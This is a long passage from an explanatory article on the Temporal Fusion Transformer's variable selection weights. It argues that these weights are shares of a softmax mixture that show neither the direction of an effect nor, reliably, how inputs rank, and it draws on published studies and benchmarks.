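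Because the joint GRN takes the whole group as input, a change in price can alter the weights of promotion and temperature as well as its own. But the weights for a given day depend only on that day's inputs in the group and the static inputs. In the Retail model, the weight on next Friday's promotion can vary with the date, the holidays, the product and the store, but not with the past week's sales.

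### From the weighted sum to a forecast

After selection, the network has one vector per time step, and the remaining layers combine these vectors across time. A recurrent network called an LSTM reads the past vectors in order and carries a running summary forward. A second LSTM starts from that summary and reads the future vectors. A gated skip connection then adds each step's selected vector back to the LSTM's output $\phi$ for that step, which is at position $n$ relative to the present:

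$$\tilde\phi(t, n) = \text{LayerNorm}\left(\tilde\xi_{t+n} + \text{GLU}(\phi(t, n))\right)$$

Static inputs also enter these layers directly. The network passes the selected static vector through four separate GRNs to make four context vectors. One, $c_s$, influences variable selection, two set the starting state of the first LSTM, and the fourth adds static information to every time step after the LSTMs. *Interpretable Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Arik and Pfister, 2021) illustrates why this helps by comparing a rural store, which may be busiest at weekends, with a city-centre shop, which has a peak every day after working hours.

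Next comes attention, which lets the forecast for one step draw directly on distant steps, such as the same hour on previous days. For each horizon $\tau$, the attention layer computes

$$\beta(t, \tau) = \sum_n \alpha(t, n, \tau)\, \tilde\theta(t, n)$$

where $\tilde\theta(t, n)$ is a transformed version of the vector at position $n$ and $\alpha$ is its attention weight. Attention weights also come from a softmax, but they divide 1 among time steps, whereas selection weights divide it among variables. A standard transformer runs several attention calculations, or heads, side by side, and each head transforms the vectors in its own way. Lim and colleagues argue that attention weights alone do not indicate importance in that design. In the TFT, all heads share one transformation and the network averages their weights, so there is a single set of attention weights to plot. In the Electricity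 and Traffic datasets, these weights peaked at intervals of one day.

Another GRN processes the attention layer's output, and a second gated skip connection adds $\tilde\phi$ back to produce the final vector $\tilde\psi$. The forecast for each quantile is a linear function of that vector:

$$\hat y(q, t, \tau) = W_q\, \tilde\psi(t, \tau) + b_q$$

The quantiles differ only in this last step. A variable therefore has the same selection weight for the median as for the 0.9 quantile, even if it mainly affects how uncertain the forecast is.

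Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce the quantile loss,

$$QL(y, \hat y, q) = q\,(y - \hat y)_+ + (1-q)\,(\hat y - y)_+$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative numbers with 0. For the 0.9 quantile, a forecast that is 10 too low costs 9 and one that is 10 too high costs 1. The loss measures only the accuracy of the forecasts. It has no term that would push the selection weights towards permutation importance or any other measure of importance.

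The weights help accuracy. When Lim and colleagues replaced them with trainable coefficients that stay the same for every input, the loss for the 0.9 quantile rose by more than 4% on average. This is evidence that varying the weights from case to case is useful, but it does not show whether they rank the variables correctly.

### The published weights

A single Retail forecast has 9 static weights, 11 × 90 past weights and 8 × 30 future weights, 1,239 in total. To summarise them, Lim and colleagues collected each variable's weights over the whole test set and reported the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. The table shows a selection from their four datasets. Electricity contains the hourly consumption of 370 customers, Traffic the hourly occupancy of San Francisco Bay Area freeways, and Volatility the daily price fluctuations of stock indices.

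| Dataset and group | Variable | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, static | Product number | 0.198 | 0.230 | 0.251 |
| Retail, past | Sales | 0.304 | 0.324 | 0.353 |
| Retail, future | National holiday | 0.145 | 0.220 | 0.242 |
| Retail, future | Promotion | 0.155 | 0.170 | 0.182 |
| Electricity, static | Customer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Electricity, past | Hour of day | 0.437 | 0.462 | 0.473 |
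| Electricity, future | Hour of day | 0.718 | 0.738 | 0.739 |
| Traffic, static | Freeway | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Traffic, future | Hour of day | 0.781 | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| Volatility, static | Region | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Volatility, past | Volatility | 0.620 | 0.647 | 0.714 |
| Volatility, future | Day of month | 0.069 | 0.635 | 0.913 |
| Volatility, future | Month | 0.008 | 0.055 | 0.713 |

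Many of the results are plausible. Past sales have the largest weight among Retail's past inputs, and the hour of day has a large weight for electricity consumption and traffic, which both follow a daily cycle. Arik and Pfister present the Retail table as a way to see "how different variables impact retail sales". That wording suggests that the weights measure effects, but promotion's weight of 0.170 does not show whether a promotion raises or lowers the forecast.

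The values of 1.000 are uninformative because Electricity, Traffic and Volatility each have only one static input, and the softmax of a single score $u$ is always $e^u/e^u = 1$. Volatility's static input, the region, would have a weight of 1.000 even if later layers did not use it.

The weights also vary more in some datasets than in others. In Traffic, the future weight on hour of day is 0.781 at all three percentiles, so it is practically constant. In Volatility, the weight on day of month ranges from 0.069 to 0.913. That entire range must come from the date and the region, because the future group contains only calendar variables and the region is the only static input. Lim and colleagues suggest that the weight may reflect turn-of-the-month effects in financial markets, but checking this would require the weight for each date, which they do not report.

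The percentiles are calculated separately for each variable, so the weights in a column of the table did not all occur together. In Volatility's future group, the five 10th percentiles add up to 0.13, the medians to 0.84 and the 90th percentiles to 2.18. Day of month cannot have a weight of 0.913 on the same day that month has a weight of 0.713, because the two would add up to more than 1.

### Shares of one group in one layer

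A selection weight is a share of a fixed total, so it depends on the other inputs in the group and can change even when its own input and score do not. If the other scores stayed the same, removing the price input from the stall's model would raise the weight of promotion from 0.245 to 0.731, while adding a second price column with the same score as the first would lower it to 0.147.

Group size matters for the same reason. Equal weights would each be 0.125 in Retail's future group and 0.091 in its past group. Lim and colleagues highlight weights above 0.1 in every group, so in their table they highlight the future weight of day of month, 0.116, even though it is below an equal share.

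Comparing one variable's past and future weights is also risky. In Retail, national holidays have a median weight of 0.138 in the past group and 0.220 in the future group. This doesn't necessarily mean that upcoming holidays matter more than past ones, because the past group also contains sales, customer transactions and oil, which together take up 0.438. Leaving these out and rescaling the other past weights to add up to 1 gives a fairer comparison.

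| Retail variable | Past weight | Past weight, rescaled | Future weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| National holiday | 0.138 | 0.248 | 0.220 |
| Month | 0.122 | 0.219 | 0.155 |
| Promotion | 0.075 | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| Local holiday | 0.068 | 0.122 | 0.151 |
| Day of week | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.065 |

After rescaling, national holidays have a slightly smaller share in the future group than in the past group, while promotion still has a larger share. The calculation is approximate because it uses medians. In the Electricity dataset, the same rescaling raises the past weight on hour of day from 0.462 to 0.724, close to its future weight of 0.738. Nearly all of the difference between the original past and future weights therefore comes from the absence of past consumption in the future group.

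Even rescaled weights describe only the mixture that one layer outputs. The selected vector for a future day has a direct path to that day's forecast through the two skip connections, while past vectors can influence the forecast only through the LSTMs and attention. Static inputs act through the four context vectors, one of which helps set the other groups' weights. The network does not compute a weight for each group as a whole, so the 0.230 for product number, 0.324 for past sales and 0.220 for national holidays are shares of three different totals. They do not show which of these inputs matters most to the forecast.

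### Why the designers preferred built-in weights

Lim and colleagues considered two common explanation methods, LIME and SHAP, unsuitable for time series because neither, in its usual form, accounts for the order of the inputs. LIME explains each prediction by fitting a separate simple model to the original model's behaviour around that data point. SHAP treats a feature's values at neighbouring time steps as independent. Yesterday's sales and today's are usually related, so Lim and colleagues expected both methods to give poor explanations.

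The TFT paper also describes limitations of models with built-in explanations. Ordinary attention can show which time steps matter but not which variables matter within a step. Some earlier forecasters weighted individual variables, but they predicted only one step ahead, and their explanations focused on single cases. TFT weights cover every horizon and are easy to summarise over a dataset. The model produces them with each forecast, without extra computation, whereas SHAP usually needs many additional predictions.

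The argument about time order is weaker than it looks, because Lim and colleagues did not compare their weights with SHAP or LIME in an experiment, and their selection layer has a similar limitation. The layer calculates each day's weights without information about other days, except what the calendar inputs provide. The LSTMs and attention relate the days to one another only after the layer has set the weights. SHAP for forecasting models has also developed since 2019. For example, Zhao and colleagues' TempShap gives each feature a separate score at each lag, and *Explaining Forecasting Models with SHAP*, from the open-source forecasting library Darts, describes a tool that works with the library's neural networks.

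### What forecasting libraries plot as importance

Many users see selection weights as bar charts in a software library. PyTorch Forecasting, a popular library, and Darts both plot static, past ("encoder") and future ("decoder") variables separately. PyTorch Forecasting's source code averages each variable's weights over the time steps of a forecast, sums these averages over all forecasts, and rescales each group to total 100%. It labels the horizontal axis "Importance in %". Darts also averages over time steps and multiplies by 100, but it draws separate charts for each series, based on a single forecast.

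Unlike Lim and colleagues' percentiles, these averages do not show how much the weights vary. A weight that is always 0.5 gives the same bar as one that is 0.1 on half of the days and 0.9 on the rest. Nixtla's *TFT*, the documentation for a model in the NeuralForecast library, also shows how to plot the weights at each time step and how to multiply past weights by the average attention to each step. Days that receive little attention then count for less, but the chart still covers only the past group.

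The Darts tutorial *Temporal Fusion Transformer* shows how the grouping affects such a chart. Its model forecasts monthly ice cream sales from the month and past sales of ice cream and heaters. Two columns, a sine and a cosine, represent the month.

| Input | Past group | Future group |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream sales | 84.7% | – |
| Heater sales | 4.8% | – |
| Month, cosine | 6.8% | 89.8% |
| Month, sine | 3.7% | 10.2% |

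The month has 10.5% of the weight in the past group. It necessarily has 100% in the future group, because that group has no other inputs. Only the split between the two month columns there could have been different, and few users would care about that.

How the analyst codes the inputs also affects the bars. PyTorch Forecasting's *Demand forecasting with the Temporal Fusion Transformer*, a tutorial on beverage sales, combines twelve kinds of special day into one variable, which gets one bar. Lim and colleagues split Retail's holidays into separate national, regional and local variables. The three median future weights add up to 0.385, more than twice the weight of promotion, but a chart would show them as three separate bars.

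An importance chart does not show whether the model forecasts well, either. The beverage tutorial reports that past sales volume is the top variable in the past group and price-related variables are among the top in the future group. In the run it displays, the TFT had a mean absolute error of 359 on the validation data, while repeating the last observed volume had an error of 293. The tutorial nevertheless describes the model as better than this baseline.

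The tutorial uses a different method, a partial dependence plot, to show how discounts affect the forecast. The plot covers 30 discount values between 0 and 30%.

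## Why a selection weight leaves the direction of an effect open

Promotion's median weight of 0.170 among Retail's future inputs does not show whether promotions raise or lower the sales forecast, because of how the TFT uses the weight.

Softmax produces only positive numbers, so a selection weight is never negative. *OmniTFT* (2025), which adapts the TFT to intensive-care data, describes the weights as "nonnegative". Each weight multiplies a vector, which in the Retail model is a list of 240 numbers. Whether that vector raises or lowers the forecast depends on how later layers convert it, and the weight contains no information about that conversion.

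In the invented TFT for the stall, price has a weight of 0.665 and a vector of (2, −1). Suppose the rest of the network multiplies each of the two numbers in the selected vector by a fixed coefficient and adds the results.

| Later coefficients | Price's term in the forecast |
|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.665 × (2 − 1) = +0.665 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.665 × (2 − 2) = 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.665 × (2 − 3) = −0.665 |

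Price has the largest weight of the three inputs in every row, but its term can be positive, zero or negative. These terms also describe only one price, while the effect of a price change depends on how the vector changes with the price.

### Two networks with the same weights and opposite effects

A real TFT has many layers between the selected vectors and the forecast, but a short construction covers all of them. Take any trained TFT that forecasts the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 quantiles. Its last layer computes each quantile as $W_q\tilde\psi + b_q$. Copy the network and change only this layer, by negating its coefficients and constants and relabelling quantile $q$ as $1-q$:

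$$W'_q = -W_{1-q}, \qquad b'_q = -b_{1-q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \hat y'(q) = -\hat y(1-q)$$

The quantiles need relabelling because negation reverses their order. If the first network forecasts 80, 100 and 130, the second forecasts −130, −100 and −80.

Suppose a higher price lowers the first network's median forecast from 100 to 90. In the second network, the same price rise moves the median from −100 to −90, which is an increase. Every other effect on the median reverses in the same way. The selection and attention weights are identical in both networks, because the TFT computes them before the last layer.

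No calculation based on these weights alone can therefore recover the direction of an effect. An analyst could average the weights, plot them over time or compare them between cases, but the result would be the same for both networks, so any direction inferred from it would be wrong for one of them.

The second network isn't a defective forecaster. It predicts the negative of the target exactly as well as the first network predicts the target, because the quantile loss is the same:

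$$QL(-y, -\hat y, 1-q) = (1-q)(\hat y - y)_+ + q\,(y - \hat y)_+ = QL(y, \hat y, q)$$

Such pairs of targets exist in practice. If a single cable connects two countries, one country's net electricity imports are the other's net exports, so a cold day that raises one country's net imports lowers the other's. Each country could train a TFT on its own net imports, and the two networks could have the same selection weights in every case. (Past values of the target are also inputs, so the second network would have to negate its first-layer coefficients for them.) Temperature would then have the same bar in both importance charts.

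This construction reverses all the effects together, but even knowing the direction of one effect would not let someone work out the others from the weights. Suppose one retailer records a 10% discount as +10 and another records it as a price change of −10. If the second retailer's network has the opposite coefficients for this column in its first, linear layer and is otherwise the same, the two networks produce the same vectors, selection weights and forecasts each day. A higher value in the column raises the forecast for one retailer and lowers it for the other, while every other input has the same effect in both networks.

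### How often attention weights mislead about direction

These constructions show that a large weight can accompany a negative influence, but not how often this happens in trained models. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) measured this for attention weights, which also come from a softmax. In models that classify text or answer questions about images, they removed or masked the input with the largest attention weight and checked whether the model became less confident in its original answer, as it should if that input supported the answer.

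| Score used to pick the input | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight × absolute gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |

The percentages are the shares of cases in which the score had the wrong sign. For the raw attention weights, a wrong sign means that the model became more confident without its supposedly most important input. In one negative review, for example, "good service" and "horrible garbage" both had positive weights, although they push the prediction in opposite directions.

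The gradient is the slope of the prediction with respect to the attention weight, so multiplying the weight by it supplies the missing sign. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to that sign. Their comparison suggests that the size of the gradient also helps to pick a better input to test, because the absolute gradient has no sign and still roughly halves the errors for Yelp reviews. The study did not include forecasting models or selection weights, so its percentages don't carry over to the TFT.

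### Effects that pass through other inputs' weights

An input to a TFT can also change the forecast by altering the weights of other inputs. Leaving out the time index, the selection layer computes the sum $\tilde\xi = \sum_j v^{(j)}\tilde\xi^{(j)}$. If a numerical input $x_i$ changes slightly, the product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \tilde\xi}{\partial x_i} = v^{(i)}\,\frac{\partial \tilde\xi^{(i)}}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j \frac{\partial v^{(j)}}{\partial x_i}\,\tilde\xi^{(j)}$$

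The first term is the input's weight multiplied by the change in the input's vector, which is the only vector that changes. The second term comes from the changes in the weights, which all depend on the whole group of inputs.

We find the resulting change in the forecast by multiplying each number in this vector by the forecast's slope with respect to it and adding the products. These slopes and the derivatives in both terms can be positive or negative, but an importance chart plots only $v^{(i)}$.

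To isolate the second term, suppose the stall's future group consists of a holiday flag, promotion and temperature, and each processed vector is a single number. The flag's number is always 0 and its weight is always 0.1. On normal days, promotion has a weight of 0.6 and temperature has a weight of 0.3. On holidays, these two weights swap.

| Processed values | Sum on a normal day | Sum on a holiday |
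|---|---|---|
| Promotion 50, temperature 10 | 0.6 × 50 + 0.3 × 10 = 33 | 0.3 × 50 + 0.6 × 10 = 21 |
| Promotion 10, temperature 50 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 21 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.6 × 50 = 33 |

The holiday lowers the sum by 12 in the first row and raises it by 12 in the second, although the weights are the same in both rows. Multiplying the flag's weight by its value doesn't reveal the direction, because the product is 0 on every day. An analyst who compared the weights on normal days and holidays would see that holidays shift weight from promotion to temperature, but would still need the processed values to know how that shift changes the sum.

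### Routes around the weights

The selection weights for changing inputs also miss what static inputs do later in the network. Jochum, Kouroudis and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated surrogate dynamics for dynamical, stochastic system evolution*, use a TFT as a fast substitute for physics simulations and supply the simulation's settings as static inputs. Only one of the four context vectors made from these settings affects the selection weights for changing inputs, and the other three bypass them. A GRN combines the one that enters after the LSTM, $c_e$, with the information from the changing inputs:

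$$\theta(t, n) = \text{GRN}\left(\tilde\phi(t, n),\, c_e\right)$$

Because a GRN can represent interactions, $c_e$ can change how the network responds to everything in $\tilde\phi$. In a retail model, a promotion could raise the forecast for one store and lower it for another, even if its selection weight is 0.17 for both.

An input's effect can also change direction from one forecast day to the next. If customers stock up during a Friday promotion, the promotion should raise Friday's forecast and lower Saturday's. A TFT can learn this pattern because its LSTM and attention carry information about Friday forward to Saturday. But Friday's promotion has only one selection weight for both effects. The same problem occurs between quantiles, since an input that makes sales less predictable may raise the 0.9 quantile and lower the 0.1 quantile.

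### Can domain knowledge supply the direction?

People who use selection weights often know which way an input should push the forecast. Lim and colleagues draw on such knowledge when they report that promotions and national holidays have the greatest influence among the future inputs in the Retail data, "in line with periods of increased customer spending". The word "increased" comes from what they know about shoppers, since the weights of 0.170 and 0.220 would be the same in the sign-reversed network.

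If a river model forecasts accurately and depends mainly on rainfall, it almost certainly predicts more water after more rain, because a model with the opposite response would have large errors. The model's accuracy and the hydrology establish this direction. The weight is only a guide to which input deserves attention, to the extent that the weights rank inputs correctly.

The reasoning is weaker when the input is less dominant or the data mix several influences. *Incorporating Uncertainty Estimation and Interpretability in Personalized Glucose Prediction* uses a TFT to forecast blood glucose up to an hour ahead for people with type 1 diabetes. One of its datasets includes carbohydrate intake and bolus insulin, which is delivered as a single dose. Carbohydrates raise blood glucose and insulin lowers it, but both inputs have positive selection weights. People also take bolus insulin before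 meals. If they don't record every meal, a model could learn that glucose usually rises after a bolus. It would then predict higher glucose after a bolus, even though the insulin itself lowers glucose. The study doesn't report whether this happened, and it claims only that the weights help estimate which inputs are "more relevant".

Sometimes an input has no single direction of effect. In the artificial electricity series that Hertel and colleagues built, holidays move demand towards zero. Since the series has both positive and negative values, a holiday lowers the forecast when past demand was positive and raises it when past demand was negative. They note that the TFT, unlike SHAP, doesn't indicate how individual features influence its predictions.

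Relying on domain knowledge for the direction also defeats one purpose of an explanation, which is checking whether the model has learned something wrong. If a TFT had learned to lower its forecast during promotions, a reader who expects promotions to increase sales would still see a large weight on promotion as confirmation.

### Can varying or normalised weights supply it?

Selection weights differ from case to case, unlike the coefficients of a linear regression, so an analyst could plot the weight of price against the price itself. A rising curve would show that price's vector makes up more of the mixture on expensive days, which is useful for finding conditions under which the model behaves differently. But the curve would look the same in the sign-reversed network, where price has the opposite effect on the median.

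Layer normalisation, the last step in each variable's GRN, gives some support to comparing the sizes of the weights. It shifts and rescales the numbers in a vector so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Without this step, a variable with a small weight could dominate the sum because its vector contained very large numbers. The support is limited because standard layer normalisation then multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned constant, which can make one variable's vector longer than another's.

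Vectors of equal length can have opposite effects. Normalising a list of two different numbers gives either (1, −1) or (−1, 1) before the learned adjustments. If a later layer used only the first number, with a positive coefficient, one vector would raise the forecast and the other would lower it by the same amount. A normalised vector may also stay the same whatever the value of its input. The input then has no effect through its own vector, but its weight is still positive.

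### How published studies describe the weights

Published studies rarely claim that a weight has a sign, but their wording often suggests more than a share of a mixture.

In *Spatially-Enhanced Temporal Fusion Transformer*, Sun, Feng and Benner (2026) extend the TFT to forecast several outputs at once and write that the weights measure the "influences" of the inputs. In one example, they forecast the current density of an electrochemical reaction driven by a known voltage signal. Among the past inputs, the voltage had a weight of 0.913 and the observed outputs had 0.087. They conclude that the predicted current is "more sensitive" to the voltage.

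Sensitivity normally means how far a prediction moves when an input moves, which the paper did not measure. Its weights come from a single test case, and the past group in this example covers only the first time step. For the 499 steps that the model forecasts, the voltage is the only input in the future group, so its weight there must be 1, as the paper points out. The voltage may well have a large effect on the current, but most of that effect would pass through a group whose weight cannot vary.

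Bashir, Henna and Furey (2025), in *Explainable AI for Smart Greenhouse Control*, use a TFT to choose among six groups of equipment settings for a tomato greenhouse, with 95% accuracy. They call three inputs with large weights, including the blackout screen and a heating pipe, "most influential" and say they indicate the model's sensitivity to shading and heating. A change in one sensor reading can make some of the six groups more likely and others less likely, so the direction of the effect would have to be given separately for each group. They also use LIME to list the influential inputs for each group, which is better suited to that question than one weight for all six.

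*Opioid misuse detection from cognitive and physiological data* first says that the weights "capture the relevance" of the inputs, and then that error rates on cognitive tasks were the most predictive input for the misuse class. But the weight doesn't belong to either class. If we swapped the labels "misuse" and "no misuse" and the corresponding outputs of the network, error rates would have the same weight and would be the most predictive input for no misuse. Many readers will infer that people who make more errors are more likely to be misusing opioids, which may be true, but the weight doesn't show it.

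Rasiya Koya and Roy (2025), in *Efficacy of Temporal Fusion Transformers for Runoff Simulation*, trained TFTs to predict river runoff, using weather and streamflow records from 531 catchments in the United States. The combined forecasts of ten TFTs were accurate, with a median score of 0.821, where 1 is perfect. Precipitation had the largest weights, followed by shortwave radiation (energy from sunlight).

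Rasiya Koya and Roy attribute the weight on radiation to snowmelt, which would increase runoff. But radiation also evaporates water, which would reduce runoff. Melting could dominate in a snowy catchment in spring and evaporation in a dry one in summer, and a large weight is compatible with either. Their explanation is a reasonable hypothesis, and plotting predicted runoff against radiation separately for snowy and snow-free catchments could test it.

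They also use the weights to judge the quality of the data. The model received three versions of each weather variable, from the datasets Daymet, Maurer and NLDAS. Daymet had the largest weights for precipitation and NLDAS for radiation. In the discussion, they say that Daymet "might" have more reliable precipitation data, but in the conclusion they say that the model "identifies" Daymet and NLDAS as reliable sources for those variables. The weights can't support the stronger claim, because three versions of the same rainfall can share the weight in different ways with little change in the forecasts, as with the stall's duplicate price columns. Removing one dataset and refitting the model would show more directly how much accuracy depends on it.

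Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026) are more careful in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, which uses a TFT to predict the moods of 133 adults from smartphone data and earlier mood reports. They say the weights reflect predictive relevance, not causal mechanisms, and call their findings about important inputs exploratory and hypothesis-generating. They also fitted linear mixed-effects models, whose coefficients have signs, to study how phone use and mood are related. Those signs describe associations in the data, but the TFT may have learned different associations.

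Even so, they suggest in their introduction that if recent screen time proved to be an important predictor of feeling worse, people could practise limiting it. A large selection weight on screen time would not justify that advice, because the weight could be just as large in a model that predicts a better mood after more screen time.

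## How well selection weights rank features

Selection weights could still rank a model's inputs correctly by importance, even though they do not show whether an input raises or lowers a prediction. Lim and colleagues made this narrower claim when they introduced the TFT, writing that the selection layer gives insight into which variables are most significant for a prediction problem and lets the network remove noisy inputs that could harm its forecasts.

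Researchers have since tested built-in weights by comparing them with known importances, retraining models without the low-ranked inputs, perturbing the inputs of trained models and altering the weights themselves. These tests have different standards for a correct ranking, so weights can pass one and fail another.

### A benchmark with known importances

Hertel and colleagues tested TFT weights on their artificial electricity data, where the true importances are known. Each of the 120,000 examples covers two weeks of hourly values. The forecaster receives the first week of demand and predicts the second. It also receives the hour, weekday, month, holidays and a temperature series for both weeks, and two noise inputs unrelated to demand.

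A short program generates each example. It draws a random base level, adds a seasonal term of at most 0.1 for the month, and repeats a random daily curve. The curve shrinks to between 50% and 90% of its size on Saturdays and further on Sundays. One day in ten is a holiday and follows the Sunday curve. The program then multiplies demand by 0.5 + 0.5 × temperature and adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05.

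Hertel and colleagues calculated the true importances by applying SHAP to this program instead of to a trained model:

1. Take a test example and keep a subset of its inputs.
2. Draw new values for the other inputs 1,000 times, generate the second week of demand each time, and average the results.
3. Add one input to the subset and repeat. The change in the average is what that input adds.
4. Average these changes over different orders of adding the inputs. This gives a SHAP value for each input and forecast hour.
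5. Add up the absolute SHAP values of each input over many examples and convert the totals to percentages.

Hertel and colleagues then compared these percentages with those from five explanation methods. The first was the TFT's selection weights. Three others, KernelSHAP, PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP, approximate SHAP values for an ordinary transformer. The fifth was SHAPformer, their own transformer, which can forecast from any subset of its inputs because they hid random inputs during training.

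| Method | Model it explains | Mean importance error, artificial data | Variation between training runs, load data | Variation between training runs, price data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection weights | TFT | 8.04 | 5.57 | 5.39 |
| KernelSHAP | Transformer | 11.09 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| PermutationSHAP | Transformer | 7.98 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| WindowSHAP | Transformer | 5.41 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| SHAPformer | SHAPformer | 1.64 | 1.60 | 1.82 |

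All the figures are in percentage points. The artificial data have eight inputs, so if the mean covers all of them, a mean error of 8.04 adds up to about 64 points. Half of that is excess importance on some inputs and half is missing importance on others, so about 32 of every 100 points of importance are on the wrong input. For SHAPformer, about 7 are.

The TFT's forecast error on the artificial data was 0.059, the same as the ordinary transformer's, and SHAPformer's was 0.060. Poor forecasting therefore does not explain the TFT's result.

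### Why the errors are hard to compare

The importance error measures how far the estimated percentages are from the true ones, not whether they rank the inputs correctly. For example, if three inputs have true importances of 50, 30 and 20 percent, estimates of 70, 20 and 10 percent rank them correctly but are off by 20, 10 and 10 percentage points.

| Reported importances | Mean error | Order |
|---|---|---|
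| 80, 15, 5 | 20 | correct |
| 50, 24, 26 | 4 | last two reversed |

The TFT could therefore have a large error and still rank its inputs well. Hertel and colleagues do not report a rank correlation, but they observe that the true importances do not resemble the past weights, the future weights, or any linear combination of the two.

The TFT's two sets of weights are hard to compare with the true percentages. The true percentages cover all eight inputs, but the future weights leave out past demand because its future values are unknown. Suppose past demand had a true importance of 40%. Even if the future weights divided the rest in perfect proportion, they would be 40 points too low for past demand and a total of 40 points too high for the other seven inputs, a mean error of 10 points per input. The article reports a single error of 8.04 for the TFT without explaining how it combines the two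 sets.

The benchmark's definition of the ground truth also favours some methods. When past demand is among the inputs kept in step 1, the program does not redraw the past week's calendar information, because it shaped that demand. Past demand therefore gets credit for the information it carries about the hour and the weekday, much as price got credit for the season in the conditional version of SHAP at the seaside stall. SHAPformer learns to forecast from partial inputs, so it can assign credit in the same way. PermutationSHAP draws missing inputs as if they were independent, so part of its error comes from using a different definition.

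PermutationSHAP was also at a disadvantage because it needs so many model calls. Explaining one forecast of real electricity load with ten random orderings of the inputs takes about 4.4 million calls, so Hertel and colleagues used only two orderings and 300 forecasts for the global importances. The TFT produces its weights in a few hundredths of a second.

None of the SHAP methods was used to explain the TFT, so the near tie between the TFT's 8.04 and PermutationSHAP's 7.98 gives little guidance on whether an analyst with a trained TFT should use its weights or calculate SHAP values. Models can also use the same data differently, as Hertel and colleagues found with real load data from Germany. SHAPformer relied most on past load, whereas the ordinary transformer relied more on the hour and weekday, according to PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP. The two models' forecast errors differed by only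 about 1%, and Hertel and colleagues consider both strategies reasonable.

The benchmark is good evidence that TFT weights do not reproduce the SHAP importances of the process that generated the data. It does not show whether the weights rank inputs by how much the TFT itself uses them.

### Weight on pure noise

The two noise inputs are a simpler test because a good forecaster should ignore them, however importance is defined. SHAPformer and PermutationSHAP effectively filtered them out, but the TFT, KernelSHAP and WindowSHAP gave them importances above zero.

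The TFT always gives noise some weight, because softmax never produces an exact zero. The size of that weight matters, but Hertel and colleagues plot it without stating the numbers. Even a large weight would not prove that the forecasts respond to the noise, because an input's processed vector may hardly change with its value. But it would still make a ranking misleading, since noise could rank above a weak but useful input such as the month.

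The SHAP methods can assign importance to noise for a different reason. Their estimates contain random errors, some positive and some negative, which do not cancel because the methods add up the absolute values of the estimates.

### Weights that change between training runs

Hertel and colleagues trained each model five times on real load data and five times on electricity prices, starting from different random values. They calculated the standard deviation of each input's importance over the five runs, then averaged over the inputs. The TFT's averages, 5.57 and 5.39 points, were about three times SHAPformer's and at least six times those of the SHAP methods applied to the transformer.

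This much variation can change a ranking. Suppose two inputs have average weights of 25% and 20%, and each varies independently between runs with a standard deviation of 5.57 points. If the variation is normally distributed, the two will be in the wrong order in about a quarter of runs. The reversal would be more common if one input tended to gain weight when the other lost it, as can easily happen when weights have a fixed total.

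The variation may arise because each run produces a new TFT and these networks rely on different inputs, in which case the weights could be right every time. The TFT's forecast errors on the load data also varied more between runs than those of the other models, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, the weights may change while the network's use of its inputs stays the same. A weight of 0.4 on the vector (2, −1) adds exactly as much to the sum as a weight of 0.2 on the vector (4, −2), and nothing in training favors one over the other.

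Calculating permutation importance for the same five TFTs would help distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a bar chart from a single training run is weak evidence about which inputs matter in the data, especially when the bars are close in length.

### Removing inputs and retraining

In *Interpretable Short-Term Electric Load Forecasting*, Nicola, Ghione and colleagues (2026) tested the weights by removing inputs. They trained a TFT to forecast the next 24 hours of electricity demand in a University of Palermo building from the previous week's data. Its average percentage error was 7.40%, compared with 9.87% for the next best model, an LSTM.

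The model's past inputs were demand, six weather variables, the month and the day of the week. Past demand had the largest average weight, and solar irradiance stood out among the weather variables. Nicola and colleagues then removed the weather variables and past demand from lowest to highest weight, and retrained the TFT on each reduced dataset. They kept the month and the day of the week throughout because these take almost no effort to obtain.

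The error rose sharply only when the last input, past demand, was removed, so it did not grow in proportion to the weight removed. Nicola and colleagues conclude that a TFT with only past demand and the calendar could forecast about as well as the full model, with less computation.

This result is useful for deciding whether to collect weather data, but it does not show that the original TFT made little use of the weather. Retraining tests how much information the remaining inputs contain, because the new model can learn from them what the old model learned from the deleted input. In the drinks stall example with two identical price columns, removing one and refitting does not reduce accuracy, even if the original model relied entirely on that column.

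Something similar may have happened with solar irradiance. Nicola and colleagues left the hour of the day out of the inputs, so the original TFT may have inferred the time of day partly from irradiance. Past demand also follows a daily cycle, so a retrained model could infer the time from that instead. Shuffling the irradiance values in the original model's inputs, without retraining it, would show how much its forecasts depended on irradiance.

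The experiment gives even weaker evidence about the order of the weather variables. If none of them improves the forecast much beyond what past demand and the calendar provide, removing them in any order would give nearly the same result. Small differences between steps may also be due to chance, since the final training loss of the full model ranged from 0.0082 to 0.0138 over ten runs. The experiment most clearly supports ranking past demand above the weather, which most forecasters would have expected.

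A ranking also covers only the inputs a model receives. The original TFT had no holiday indicator, and its error was above the yearly average on 32 of 52 holidays. Adding an indicator reduced this to 15 holidays. The original weights added up to 100% without the indicator, so nobody could have discovered that it was missing by looking at them.

### Correlated inputs and the order of the bars

Correlation can also distort a ranking even when no input is removed. *OmniTFT* warns that selection weight can spread thinly across many closely related inputs. For example, a river model might give 0.10 to each of three rainfall records and 0.15 to solar radiation. Radiation would then rank highest of the four, although the rainfall records together had twice its weight.

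OmniTFT adds up the weights within groups of inputs and trains the network to concentrate its weight on fewer groups. Grouping avoids the problem of the three rainfall bars if all three records belong to the same group. The training makes the differences between groups larger, but it does not ensure that the forecasts depend most on the group with the largest weight.

### Disturbing the inputs of a trained model

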